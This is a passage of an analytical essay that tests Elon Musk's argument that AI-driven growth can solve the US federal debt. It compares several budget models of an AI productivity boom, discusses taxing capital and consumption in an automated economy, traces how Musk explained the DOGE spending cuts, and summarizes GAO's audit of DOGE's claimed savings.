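Double-digit growth by mid-2027 would therefore have to come almost entirely from AI that works on computers. That AI would have to add about 8 percentage points a year to CBO's projection for growth to reach 10 percent. If Jones and Tonetti are right about weak links, automating every cognitive task in the economy would sustain growth at that rate for a little over two years, or about five with their more generous elasticity of 0.5. After that, growth would depend on robots or further advances in technology.

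## What budget models find when AI growth is added

Musk's argument also depends on growth repairing the federal budget. Several groups of economists tested this idea in 2026 by adding an AI boom to budget projections. Almost all found that a boom would help, but seldom enough to stop the debt ratio from rising. The booms they tested were far smaller than the one Musk expects.

### How growth reaches the budget

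Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) trace the effects in the most detail in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* They start from CBO's long-term projection, in which the debt ratio reaches 175 percent in 2056, and raise total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy, from 1.1 percent a year to 1.6 percent. Faster productivity growth also attracts investment, and GDP ends up 5 percent above the projection after ten years and 16 percent above it after thirty.

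Revenue rises slightly faster than incomes. Income tax brackets rise with prices or not at all, so people whose real incomes grow pay a larger share of their income in tax. After thirty years, this adds only 0.14 percent of GDP to revenue.

Spending other than interest grows more slowly than GDP. A new retiree's Social Security benefit depends on wages across the economy, but after retirement the benefit rises only with prices, so people who have already retired gain nothing from faster growth. Faster growth also leaves fewer people poor enough to qualify for Medicaid. Part of the effect comes from CBO's methods. For the first ten years of its alternative scenarios, CBO assumes that growth does not affect Medicare spending. Dynan and colleagues also follow CBO in assuming that discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which includes most defense spending, rises only with inflation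 for the first decade. With the extra growth, this part of the budget shrinks to 4.5 percent of GDP by 2056, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025.

Growth also makes existing debt smaller relative to GDP, but higher interest rates offset part of that gain. CBO expects rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If rates did not rise, debt in 2056 would be lower by a further 12 percent of GDP.

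Altogether, the extra growth lowers the debt ratio in 2056 by 39 points, to about 136 percent, offsetting roughly half of the projected rise. Slower-growing spending accounts for 30 of those points and revenue for 2. The other 7 come from the gain on existing debt, net of higher interest. CBO got a similar result in 2025, when it projected that an extra half point of productivity growth would leave debt at 113 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 156 percent, as reported in The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025).

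Other economists describe mostly the same benefit as a gain in revenue. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, estimates that an extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, about what the technology boom of 1995 to 2005 brought, would raise annual revenue by $834 billion in 2036. The budget improves because faster growth raises revenue a lot in dollars but changes spending little. Spending therefore falls as a share of GDP, while revenue's share changes little.

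### Why the saving may be partly illusory

Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory", because Congress may not let spending grow more slowly than GDP. Revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and spending on benefits other than Social Security and the main health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP in sixty years. Defense spending has shown none in thirty years. When the country got richer, Congress generally spent more or cut taxes.

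If Congress kept all noninterest spending at the share of GDP that CBO projects, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain. That is probably too pessimistic, since the slower growth of retirees' benefits is written into law and would continue unless Congress changed it. But Congress has to pass discretionary spending every year, so lawmakers would have to keep choosing to let it shrink relative to the economy. Holding it down would also become harder, because the government competes with private employers for nurses, engineers and soldiers, whose wages would be rising.

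Faster growth makes these choices harder. If real wages rose by 10 percent a year, a Social Security benefit that started at 40 percent of the average wage would be worth about 15 percent of it ten years later. Although the benefit would buy as much as before, retirees would see everyone else become more than twice as rich, and they vote in large numbers. But Congress could raise benefits 3 or 4 percent a year faster than inflation, which would be very generous by past standards, and spending on them would still fall quickly relative to GDP.

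### When the gains go to capital

The budget also depends on who earns the new income. Dynan and colleagues tested a version of their half-point boom in which all the gains go to the richest fifth of households. The debt ratio then falls by 49 points instead of 39, because those households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. A third version adds job losses for 2 percent of workers and leaves the debt about the same, but only because Dynan and colleagues assume that others work more and total output doesn't fall.

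The fourth scenario is the closest to Musk's. TFP grows one percentage point faster than CBO projects, and GDP is 35 percent higher after thirty years. Unemployment ends up 2 points higher and labor force participation 4 points lower. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth. This scenario adds twice as much growth but lowers the debt ratio by the same 49 points, to about 126 percent. If well-paid workers shared in the gains, it would lower the ratio by 94 points, to about 81 percent, which is below today's level.

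The missing 45 points come from the tax rate on capital income, which Dynan and colleagues put at 15 percent. They built that figure up from rough estimates:

- New investments that earn just enough to cover the cost of funding them pay about 10 percent.
- Profits above that level, and income from existing assets, pay about 28 percent. This combines the 21 percent corporate tax with an effective capital gains tax of 9 percent, which is low because owners can delay the tax until they sell and heirs can escape much of it.
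- An equal mix of the two gives 19 percent, and an allowance for tax evasion brings it down to 15.

Because 15 percent is below the average rate, each extra dollar of capital income adds to revenue but lowers revenue as a share of GDP. If a few AI companies earned enormous profits, as Musk expects, more of the income would fall in the group taxed at 28 percent. That rate is higher than the 25.9 percent that the top fifth pays on average, so most of the decline in that share could disappear.

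The Budget Lab at Yale, a research center that models federal policy, studied the same problem over a shorter period. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reported the results in July. With GDP growing 3.3 percent a year and labor's share of income falling, federal revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030, enough to cover about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO projects for that year. With slower growth from AI, revenue would hardly change.

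Four years of growth at 3.3 percent instead of CBO's 1.8 percent would add about $2.2 trillion to GDP in 2030. The Yale estimate implies that the government would collect roughly 10 cents of each extra dollar, compared with about 17 cents across the economy today. The top tax rate is 37 percent on wages but 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which own a lot of capital, are also sheltered from tax. John Iselin, one of the Yale researchers, told Axios that without major changes to capital taxation the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table".

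ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if labor's share fell dramatically for many years. ITIF thinks this is highly unlikely because displaced workers usually find other jobs. That may well be right about a modest boom, but Musk can't easily use the argument because the growth he expects comes from machines that replace people.

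### Displaced workers, longer lives and an arms race

AI could also add to federal spending in ways that an ordinary productivity boom would not. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) starts with a "once-in-a-generation" boom that raises productivity broadly. This boom cuts the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent, which would leave the budget in surplus before interest payments. The paper also describes the cut as about 5 points by 2036, presumably because CBO expects the deficit to be 6.7 percent by then. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) gives the equivalent in dollars.

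Harris and colleagues then add five effects specific to AI, which together take back between half and two-thirds of the improvement, according to Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*. That would leave a reduction of roughly $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion. Bove reports sizes for four of the effects:

| Effect | Size by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Longer lives | 3 million more people of retirement age |
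| Lost jobs | About 6 million fewer people working |
| Higher interest rates | About $60 billion more in interest |
| AI arms race | Over $350 billion more in defense spending over ten years |

The fifth effect, the shift of income from labor to capital, may be one of the largest, but Bove gives no amount for it. The arms race averages about $35 billion a year. Together with $60 billion of extra interest, that is less than a tenth of the loss. Three million more retirees would cost about $130 billion a year at the $42,400 the government now spends on each. Lower tax revenue, from fewer workers and from lightly taxed capital, probably accounts for most of the rest.

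The estimate for longer lives looks high for such a short period. About 3 million Americans die each year, so AI would have to delay roughly one death in ten throughout the decade. Bove cites a hospital algorithm that identifies patients at risk of sepsis and was associated with a 17 percent fall in mortality, but a tool for one condition lowers the national death rate by much less.

AI might also make health care cheaper, since administration accounts for about a quarter of its cost. But in an earlier study of AI and health, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2024) found that the deficit in 2044 could be anywhere from 1.63 percent of GDP larger to 0.82 percent of GDP smaller, depending on how AI changed death rates, prices and the demand for care. Riedl doubts the savings would be large, because doctors and insurers have kept much of the benefit of past efficiency gains and because better medicine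 postpones the costs of a final illness without removing them.

The interest estimate, by contrast, looks low. Even if the $60 billion is an annual figure, it implies a rate increase of only about 0.1 percentage points on the debt CBO projects for 2036. Riedl assumes an increase of 0.4 points, which costs $240 billion a year. Under CBO's rule of thumb, interest rates would rise by about as much as TFP growth, so a once-in-a-generation boom could raise interest costs by far more than either estimate.

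The cost of displaced workers depends partly on how generous Congress is. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes another Yale study, published in May, which used forecasts from a survey of economists and technologists. In it, productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. If everyone who loses a job finds another, the debt ratio in 2035 is 100 percent, about the same as today, compared with 118 percent without the AI boom.

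If some workers leave the labor force and each receives $5,500 a year in aid, about the current level of unemployment benefits, the ratio reaches 108 percent. If each receives about $42,000, similar to what retirees receive, it reaches 112 percent. Losing the workers and paying the modest aid therefore raises the ratio by nearly 8 points, and the more generous aid adds only 4 more. Most of the increase comes from people no longer producing and paying taxes. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be "some kind of free, infinite money tree", an image close to Musk's infinite money glitch.

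Yale's model is simple, and the benefits it projects are large relative to the 0.7 points of extra productivity growth it assumes. In its full-employment case, the 2035 deficit falls from 6.2 to 3.7 percent of GDP. Third Way reports a smaller improvement from Yale's work, 1.6 points, or 0.8 once the model includes disruption to jobs. Using the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast of AI's effect on productivity, Third Way itself estimates that by 2035 the deficit would be only 0.3 points of GDP lower and the debt about $435 billion lower.

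Riedl considers two kinds of job loss. In one, layoffs leave 2 million to 3 million people out of work at any time. In the other, which Riedl thinks has already begun, 4 million to 5 million young people start out in worse jobs than they would have had, or in none. Either could use up 15 to 40 percent of the new revenue. Riedl assumes 25 percent, or $250 billion a year.

Riedl expects an extra percentage point of productivity growth to reduce the 2036 deficit by about $600 billion, after adding some savings on federal staff and subtracting the costs of displacement and higher interest. That is a little over an eighth of the $4.4 trillion deficit in Riedl's projection, which assumes that Congress extends current policies. This comparison understates how much AI would help, because CBO projects a 2036 deficit of only about $3.1 trillion, and the debt can be stabilized without eliminating the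 deficit. A saving of $600 billion would be about 1.3 percent of GDP, more than half of the roughly 2 percent needed to hold the debt ratio steady under CBO's projections.

Riedl also calculates that balancing the budget through growth would require productivity growth to rise permanently from 1.5 percent a year to about 5.5 percent. That estimate excludes the higher interest and the aid to workers that such a boom would bring. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that growth on this scale is possible and that the budget "may balance without us doing anything".

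### A model in which deficits get worse

In one model, faster growth makes the deficit larger. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) presents results for productivity growth of 2.7 percent a year instead of 1.8 percent. The deficit in 2035 is 7.9 percent of GDP with the faster growth and 7.2 percent with the slower growth, even though faster growth raises income per person by about $8,000.

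Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that productivity rises everywhere except in health care. Hospitals then have to raise wages to keep staff who could earn more elsewhere, but each worker treats no more patients than before, so medical prices rise faster. Richer people also want more care. Health spending reaches 21.7 percent of GDP instead of 21 percent, and the government pays about half of it, so the deficit grows by roughly 0.35 percent of GDP. The second assumption is that the real interest rate on government debt is half a percentage point higher than it otherwise would be. Because the debt is somewhat larger than GDP, this adds about 0.6 percent of GDP to the deficit.

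In the model, interest rates rise by half a point in response to 0.9 points of extra growth, a smaller response than CBO assumes. The model differs from the others mainly in health care and in how little the rest of the budget improves. Higher revenue and slower growth in other spending together offset only about a quarter of a point, whereas Dynan and colleagues expect slower spending growth to provide most of the benefit.

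The health care assumption is plausible for the near future, because hospitals have been slow to adopt AI. But it fits poorly with Musk's forecast that robots will eventually do every kind of physical work, including nursing.

| Model and scenario | Growth added | Measure | Without the AI boom | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues, all incomes rise | 0.5 points of TFP growth | Debt ratio, 2056 | 175% | 136% |
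| Gains go to the top fifth | 0.5 points of TFP growth | Debt ratio, 2056 | 175% | 126% |
| Gains go to capital, with job losses | 1 point of TFP growth | Debt ratio, 2056 | 175% | 126% |
| Gains shared with well-paid workers | 1 point of TFP growth | Debt ratio, 2056 | 175% | 81% |
| CBO's 2025 test, from The Irish Times | 0.5 points of productivity growth | Debt ratio, 2055 | 156% | 113% |
| Yale (May), from Axios, full employment | 0.7 points of productivity growth | Debt ratio, 2035 | 118% | 100% |
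| Displaced workers, modest aid | 0.7 points of productivity growth | Debt ratio, 2035 | 118% | 108% |
| Displaced workers, generous aid | 0.7 points of productivity growth | Debt ratio, 2035 | 118% | 112% |
| Yale (July), from Axios, labor share falls | GDP growth of 3.3% | Deficit, 2030 | $2.2 trillion | About $2.0 trillion |
| Harris and colleagues, broad boom | "Once-in-a-generation" | Deficit, 2036 | Almost 7% of GDP | 2% of GDP |
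| With the five AI effects | "Once-in-a-generation" | Deficit, 2036 | Almost 7% of GDP | About 4% to 5% of GDP |
| Riedl | 1 point of productivity growth | Deficit, 2036 | $4.4 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| Third Way, using Penn Wharton's forecast | GDP 1.9% higher by 2035 | Deficit, 2035 | Not given | Lower by 0.3% of GDP |
| Washington Examiner | 0.9 points of productivity growth | Deficit, 2035 | 7.2% of GDP | 7.9% of GDP |

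### What double-digit growth would do

The models that specify the extra growth add at most about 1.5 percentage points a year, while Musk expects growth about 8 points higher than CBO does. The models are good evidence that a boom like that of the 1990s would not be enough to solve the debt problem, but they were not built for growth on the scale Musk expects, so scaling up their results would be unreliable.

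A rough projection can start from fiscal 2026, when debt was about 100 percent of GDP, revenue 16.8 percent and noninterest spending 19.7 percent. It uses nominal growth of 12 percent a year for ten years, which requires the Fed to prevent the deflation Musk has forecast. Unlike in the earlier worked example, spending can grow more slowly than the economy. In the first row, it grows by 3.9 percent a year, as fast as CBO expects GDP to grow without a boom.

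| What happens to spending and taxes | Debt ratio after ten years, interest rate 3.4% | Debt ratio after ten years, interest rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 3.9% a year, revenue grows with GDP | 16% | 50% |
| The same, with extra income taxed like capital | 27% | 64% |
| The same, with all income taxed like capital from the first year | 48% | 92% |
| Spending grows 3.9% a year, plus a basic income of $15,000 a person | 80% | 138% |
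| Spending grows as fast as GDP | 66% | 110% |

"Taxed like capital" means taxed at 15 percent, the rate Dynan and colleagues use, instead of the 20.6 percent average, so the government collects 27 percent less on each dollar.

The first row strongly supports Musk's premise, more than any other row. At today's average interest rate, the budget would balance in the fifth year. Even if the average rate jumped to 10 percent immediately, the debt ratio would halve in a decade. Light taxation of capital, the main problem in the models of smaller booms, matters less when growth is this fast because it would slow the improvement but not stop it.

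Spending matters more. In the first row, noninterest spending falls from almost 20 percent of GDP to about 9 percent, an extraordinary change in the size of government. If spending instead kept up with GDP and interest rates rose to 10 percent, the debt ratio would be higher than it is now even after ten years of double-digit growth.

Musk wants the government to spend much more. The basic income in the table is an annual payment of $15,000 to every person, rising only with prices. Dynan and colleagues put its cost at over $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. The payment is slightly below the poverty line for a single person, so Musk's "universal high income" would presumably cost several times as much. Double-digit growth could pay for the $15,000 payment and still reduce the debt ratio if interest rates were low, but not if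 they were high.

### Taxes for an automated economy

The projection assumes that the government can collect at least 15 percent of capital income. This assumption may fail if machines do nearly all the work. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. They also describe AI systems that run whole companies and reinvest almost everything they earn, leaving little taxable profit. Musk predicts companies of AI and robots much like these.

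Raising taxes on the remaining wages would not help for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the most that labor taxes can raise, as a share of output:

largest possible revenue = *s* / (1 + *ε* × *s*)

Here *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how much people cut back their work when take-home pay falls. With *ε* at 0.5 and today's labor share of about two-thirds, the limit is half of output. If the labor share falls to 10 percent, the limit drops to 9.5 percent of output, below today's federal revenue of about 17 percent of GDP, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 95 percent.

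Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving to taxes on consumption as labor's role shrinks. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. People pay it when they spend money from any source, and saving does not increase the bill. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing robots or computing power at this stage because that would make each new machine more expensive. Governments could instead tax the robot and AI services that households buy.

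A consumption tax would suit Musk's scenario, which depends on heavy investment in machines, but the rate would be high. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a rate of about 37.5 percent could replace every federal, state and local tax in today's economy. If companies doubled investment from 20 to 40 percent of output, as double-digit growth might require, and households consumed that much less, the rate would have to be about 54 percent to raise the same share of GDP.

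Even a consumption tax might eventually fail if machines used most of the economy's output for purposes unrelated to human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the machines' capital directly. They treat setting the tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch now and how many to leave to breed. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent. At that rate, the tax would raise 10 percent of GDP if the machines were worth two and a half years of output, as capital is today, and 4 percent if they were worth one year. Both amounts are well short of what the federal government now collects.

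Dynan and colleagues discuss less radical options for the coming decade, including a higher corporate tax rate and an end to the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on past capital gains. Both changes would give the government more of the income from an AI boom, but they would reduce investment somewhat, and some capital might move abroad. Dynan and colleagues also consider a public fund that owns shares in companies, so that the government receives part of their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take half the equity of the largest AI companies. Riedl objects that this would bring in no money until the government sold shares or the companies paid dividends, which they may not do for years.

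All these changes need legislation, and Dynan and colleagues warn against waiting too long to pass it. If most of the gains go to a small group of owners, those owners may be powerful enough to block new taxes by the time the need for them is obvious. The United States has no federal consumption tax of the kind Korinek and Lockwood recommend, so Congress would have to create one during a boom that Musk expects to begin by mid-2027.

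## How Musk has explained the DOGE cuts

Musk's remaining premise is that spending cuts can delay a crisis until AI arrives. He told Patel he had hoped DOGE would do this, but while he was making the cuts he gave other reasons for them. In his major interviews, he first clearly linked DOGE's savings to gaining time for AI at the end of October 2025, five months after he left Washington. He may have done so earlier on X, where he posts often.

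### Debt warnings and savings targets

Musk was concerned about the debt before DOGE existed. In February 2024 he wrote on X that its growth was "unsustainable" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk weighs in on U.S. national debt debate*). He did not mention AI in the post, which responded to Treasury figures showing that the government had spent $357 billion on interest and $283 billion on the military since the fiscal year began. (Hetzner calls this ten months of spending, but it was four.) Musk made the same comparison between interest and military spending when he spoke to Patel two years later.

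At a Trump rally in New York on 27 October 2024, Musk promised to cut the federal budget by "at least" $2 trillion, according to Tech.co's *DOGE Can't Save $2 Trillion in Spend, Admits Musk*. By 8 January 2025, twelve days before Trump created DOGE, Musk was calling $2 trillion the best case and saying there was a good chance of saving half that. He argued that halving the deficit would "free up the economy" to grow, output would keep pace with the money supply, and "there will be no inflation" (Luhby 2025, reporting for CNN).

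In January, Musk expected spending cuts to bring output and money into balance. When he discussed AI with Kamath that November, he used the same theory of prices but relied on AI and robots to do this instead.

In March 2025, Musk told Senator Ted Cruz that he was reasonably confident of net savings of $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Later in the conversation, he predicted that within ten years AI would be smarter than the smartest human and robots would make goods and services almost free, and he put the chance of "extreme prosperity for all" at 80 percent. He called DOGE's work "essential for the future of civilization", but did not say that it was keeping the country solvent until AI brought that prosperity. On Joe Rogan's podcast a few weeks earlier, he had described DOGE as existential at some points and played down its scope at others, Deccan Herald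 reported.

Musk broke with Trump in June 2025 over the president's tax and spending bill, which he called "utterly insane and destructive", according to CTV News. Pringle noted that he also complained that the bill undermined DOGE's work. The CBO estimated that it would add $2.4 trillion to the debt over ten years, an average of $240 billion a year, which is about as much as Musk later guessed DOGE had saved. His willingness to fall out with the president suggests he was sincerely worried about the debt, whatever part AI played in his thinking.

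Musk's figures for DOGE's yearly savings fell by at least 85 percent between October 2024 and October 2025. The table takes his figures at face value and applies them to the earlier worked example, in which the debt ratio rises by 2.1 points in a year without cuts. The December 2025 figure comes from Fortune (2025) and the last figure from Patel's transcript.

| Date | Musk's figure for yearly savings | Change in the debt ratio after one year |
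|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | At least $2 trillion (promise) | Falls by 4.1 points |
| January 2025 | $1 trillion ("a good shot") | Falls by 1.0 |
| March 2025 | $1 trillion in fiscal 2026 (forecast) | Falls by 1.0 |
| October 2025 | $200 billion to $300 billion (guess) | Rises by 1.2 to 1.5 |
| December 2025 | Up to $200 billion, from stopping "zombie payments" | Rises by 1.5 |
| February 2026 | $100 billion to $200 billion, from requiring codes on Treasury payments | Rises by 1.5 to 1.8 |

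Buying time would have been an odd aim for cuts as large as Musk first promised. Savings of $1 trillion a year would have stopped the debt ratio from rising without AI, if they lasted and grew with the economy. His original target therefore contradicts his later claim that only AI and robots can solve the debt. Only the smaller savings he claimed afterward would leave the country needing another remedy.

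### When AI entered the explanation

In September 2025, a host of the All-In podcast asked Musk at the podcast's conference, the All-In Summit, what he had learned in Washington. Musk replied that the government was "basically unfixable". Mediaite's *Elon Musk Complains ‘The Government Is Basically Unfixable’* also quotes him: "if AI and robots do not solve our national debt, we're toast". He was presenting AI as the remedy for the debt, but he had not yet said that the cuts were meant to allow time for AI to work.

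Musk connected the DOGE cuts to this argument on Joe Rogan's podcast on 31 October 2025. In Speak AI's machine-made transcript, *#2404*, he says that even with all the savings "you're only delaying the day of reckoning", and that reducing waste and fraud "can give us a longer runway". He said that solving the debt through cuts alone would take measures on the scale of Genghis Khan, which a democratic country could not adopt, and that he had therefore concluded that AI and robotics were the only solution.

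This is almost all of the sixth premise, but Musk presents it as a description of what savings can achieve. He did not tell Rogan that he had gone to Washington to lengthen the runway. His wording suggests that finding out how little he could cut led him to his view of AI, or at least confirmed it.

A month later he repeated to Kamath that only AI and robotics could solve the debt. In December he told Katie Miller, a podcaster and former DOGE spokeswoman, that DOGE had been "somewhat successful". When she asked whether he would do it again, he said he didn't think so and would have worked on his companies instead, Newsday reported. His answer is surprising because he believed DOGE had given the country time it badly needed.

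In the February 2026 interview, Musk said his motive for the cuts was to buy time for AI. But in the same conversation he described his original thought as "let's try to cut some amount of waste and pork". He may well have had both motives, but his statements at the time of the cuts support only the aim of cutting waste, along with a general fear of the debt. Buying time for AI was therefore probably an explanation he arrived at later.

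That doesn't make it a bad argument. Cuts can buy time whether or not anyone intended them to.

### Patel's objection and Musk's replies

A rough calculation supports Patel's doubt that cuts matter much if a boom is coming. If nominal GDP grew 12 percent in a year, instead of the 3.9 percent CBO projects, it would be about $2.6 trillion larger. If the government collected its usual share, annual revenue would rise by more than $400 billion, about twice as much as $200 billion of savings. Even if the new income were taxed as lightly as capital, the gain would be over $300 billion, and a second year of growth would add more.

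After Musk defended the cuts as a way to buy time, Patel accepted that AI and robotics mattered for growth but asked why Musk hadn't tackled the obstacles to them, such as permitting and the tariffs on certain components. Musk had complained about both.

Musk replied, "I'm not the president." This is a fair answer on tariffs, because Trump is deeply attached to them and Musk had no power to remove them. It is less convincing on permitting, where his request would have been much closer to what Trump already wanted. Musk wasn't the president when he cut contracts and staff either. He had influence with Trump for a few months, and Patel was asking why he had used so much of it on cuts.

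Musk also said that even obvious waste is extremely hard to cut, because the government responds to whoever is complaining. He said that people who lose fraudulent payments invent sympathetic reasons to keep them. He had told Rogan that Republicans also complained loudly when groups on their side lost funding. He admitted to Patel, "Perhaps I should have known better." This may explain why DOGE fell so far short of its targets, but it strengthens Patel's objection, because if cutting waste is that hard, the same effort might have achieved more elsewhere. Musk could have given a better reply by arguing that permitting reform faces equally fierce complaints from neighbors and environmental groups.

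Musk's own management method also supports Patel's position. Musk said in the interview that he spends his time on the "limiting factor", whatever is holding a project back most. For AI in 2026, that was electricity. Easier permits and cheaper components could speed up the supply of electricity, but trimming the federal payroll does not.

### When buying time makes sense

Suppose a debt crisis would begin in 2045 without cuts and in 2047 with them. The cuts would save the country only if AI repaired the budget between those dates. If AI did so by 2044, the country would have avoided the crisis without the cuts, and if it took until 2048, the crisis would come first.

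Bringing AI forward by two years would prevent a debt crisis in the same cases as spending cuts that delay the crisis by two years. It would also bring the extra income from AI two years sooner, which cuts would not. For someone as sure of AI as Musk is, removing obstacles to it is therefore the better way to avoid the crisis, unless cuts are much easier to make, and his experience in Washington suggests they aren't.

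The cuts also matter little if Musk's dates are right. If his boom began by mid-2027, the budget could balance around 2032 in the most favorable of the earlier projections. For DOGE to have been decisive on that timetable, the crisis would have to come more than a decade before Smetters and He expect the debt to reach its limit. A panic among lenders could cause a crisis that early, but lenders who shared Musk's confidence in AI would have little reason to panic.

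The cuts also have to be large enough. Savings of $200 billion a year would slow the rise in the ratio of debt to GDP by about 0.6 percentage points a year, which would make a large difference over decades. Over the year or two before Musk expects the boom, they would leave the ratio about one point lower than it would otherwise be. It is hard to believe that lenders would accept debt of 102 percent of GDP but refuse to lend at 103 percent.

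Musk's defense of the cuts works better as an argument for insurance, because cuts would limit the damage if he is wrong about when AI will transform the economy. He told Patel and Collison that he generally sets deadlines he thinks he has a 50 percent chance of meeting, "which means that it'll be late half the time". He was talking about engineering projects, and national growth depends on many more things outside his control.

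Smetters and He's estimates give a rough value for this insurance. They put the chance of reaching the debt limit within 14 years at 25 percent if health care costs grow as they have in the past. That averages a little under 2 percentage points a year, with less of the risk in the early years. If AI came a decade later than Musk predicts, delaying the crisis by a year might lower the chance of it arriving before AI by about 2 points. If AI came on his schedule, the benefit would be close to zero.

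Reducing the risk of a national fiscal crisis by two percentage points is worthwhile if the drawbacks are small. But this insurance argument supports any measure that reduces borrowing, including the tax increases Musk never discussed. It also appeals most to people who reject his third premise, that only AI can solve the debt. If that premise is true and AI never arrives, the cuts are useless because they only postpone bankruptcy. If taxes and spending restraint can also solve the debt, every dollar saved now makes the later adjustment smaller, with or without AI.

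### Musk's remarks in late 2026

In October 2026 Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that the country would not solve the debt "by trying to save our way there". *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the interview from an Axios report. Taken literally, the remark does not contradict the sixth premise, because savings that can't solve the debt can still delay a crisis, as Musk had told Rogan.

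The reasons he gave Isaacson are more damaging to his argument. He said that almost nobody in the White House, Congress or the courts wanted to cut spending, except a few people such as Senator Rand Paul. If so, the large and lasting cuts needed to buy much time were never likely. Musk thought cuts could happen if Trump made them his main goal, but said that "President Trump likes to be liked". On this account, the obstacle is partly one president's priorities, which is a weak basis for saying that only AI can ever work.

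Musk also told Isaacson that he got carried away with DOGE. He said he should have stayed in the background for a month or two, instead of spending four months in the White House, and "gone back and focused on AI a little sooner". This nearly concedes Patel's point about where Musk's effort would have done the most good, although Patel had suggested changing policy and Musk was talking about running his companies.

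His regret may be mostly commercial. He had reminded Miller that protesters burned Teslas while he was in Washington. He had also told Kamath that AI and robots on a very large scale would come "without me, whether I like it or not", according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive*. If that is true, his four months at DOGE hurt his companies more than the country, which in that respect gave up little for the insurance.

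Musk returned to the debt at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in Austin on 3 December 2026, in a speech of more than an hour that was mainly about robots and AI, according to 界面's *马斯克在特斯拉股东大会力推机器人与AI战略，回避SpaceX合并议题* (2026). He said the United States could probably solve the problem only with robots and artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, according to Kommersant's *Маск* (2026). He put the deficit at $2 trillion a year, the same figure he had used in January 2025 when he hoped to halve it. Kommersant did not report him mentioning spending cuts. He said Tesla wanted to help reach a future of "amazing abundance" sooner.

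## What DOGE saved and how much time that bought

DOGE says it saved $215 billion, far less than the $1 trillion Musk had forecast for fiscal 2026 alone. Federal spending rose to $7.4 trillion that year. DOGE's figure is about 3 percent of that total, and much of it is not an annual saving.

### What the auditors found

DOGE published its savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which it launched in February 2025 and last updated on 1 January 2026. About $110 billion of the $215 billion total comes from contracts, grants and leases. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, attributes the other $105 billion to categories such as staff cuts, program changes and lighter regulation. Lighter regulation may save money for companies instead of the Treasury, in which case it does little to reduce the deficit.

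Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), spent more than a year checking the $110 billion. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) concludes that some of the savings are incorrect or lack supporting evidence. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

Contracts account for $61 billion. DOGE said it calculated each saving as the most the contract allowed the government to spend, including optional extensions, minus the amount already committed. If an agency could spend up to $100 million and had committed $40 million, DOGE would count $60 million as saved, even if the agency had never planned to spend it. GAO could reproduce only $16.8 billion of the savings with this method. For another $24.3 billion, GAO could not determine DOGE's method.

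DOGE listed every contract as terminated. Federal procurement records show that agencies fully or partly terminated contracts worth 43 percent of the claimed savings, or about $26 billion. They took no such action on contracts worth $27.4 billion, and GAO could not identify the rest. Two of the contracts that survived account for more than 9 percent of all the contract savings:

- DOGE claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer support at military hospitals and clinics. After talking to defense officials, DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone, but the claim stayed on the page.
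- It claimed $4 billion from an Air Force contract to modernize computer networks. The Air Force had lowered the spending limit by $3.75 billion, but an official told GAO that the limit could go back up if the work required it.

GAO examined 21 contracts in detail and found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million of committed money, about $50 million of it from a COVID-19 testing contract on which DOGE had claimed no savings. DOGE had claimed more than $5.8 billion in savings on six of the 21. The sample was not designed to represent all 13,000 or so contracts, so scaling up the result would be unfair to DOGE. Agencies had also reduced the scope or limits of some contracts, which may reduce later spending.

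Some of the work behind DOGE's claimed savings continued under new contracts. For example, DOGE claimed more than $28 million in savings from a contract to modernize financial management at a defense security agency. The Air Force, which managed the contract, extended it by six months and then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work, without competition.

Grants make up most of the remaining $49 billion. GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of those savings or say whether they were too high or too low.

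Leases are a tiny part of the total but the easiest to check, because the government tracks when each one ends. DOGE's page listed $113 million in savings from 264 leases, but its entries added up to $53.5 million. The government had started ending 108 of the leases before DOGE existed. After removing those and correcting other errors, GAO calculated savings of $31.8 million, without subtracting moving costs or termination fees.

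FedScoop notes that The New York Times had already documented errors and deletions on the page, and Taxpayers for Common Sense had pointed out double counting when it first appeared.

### Whether the money stayed unspent

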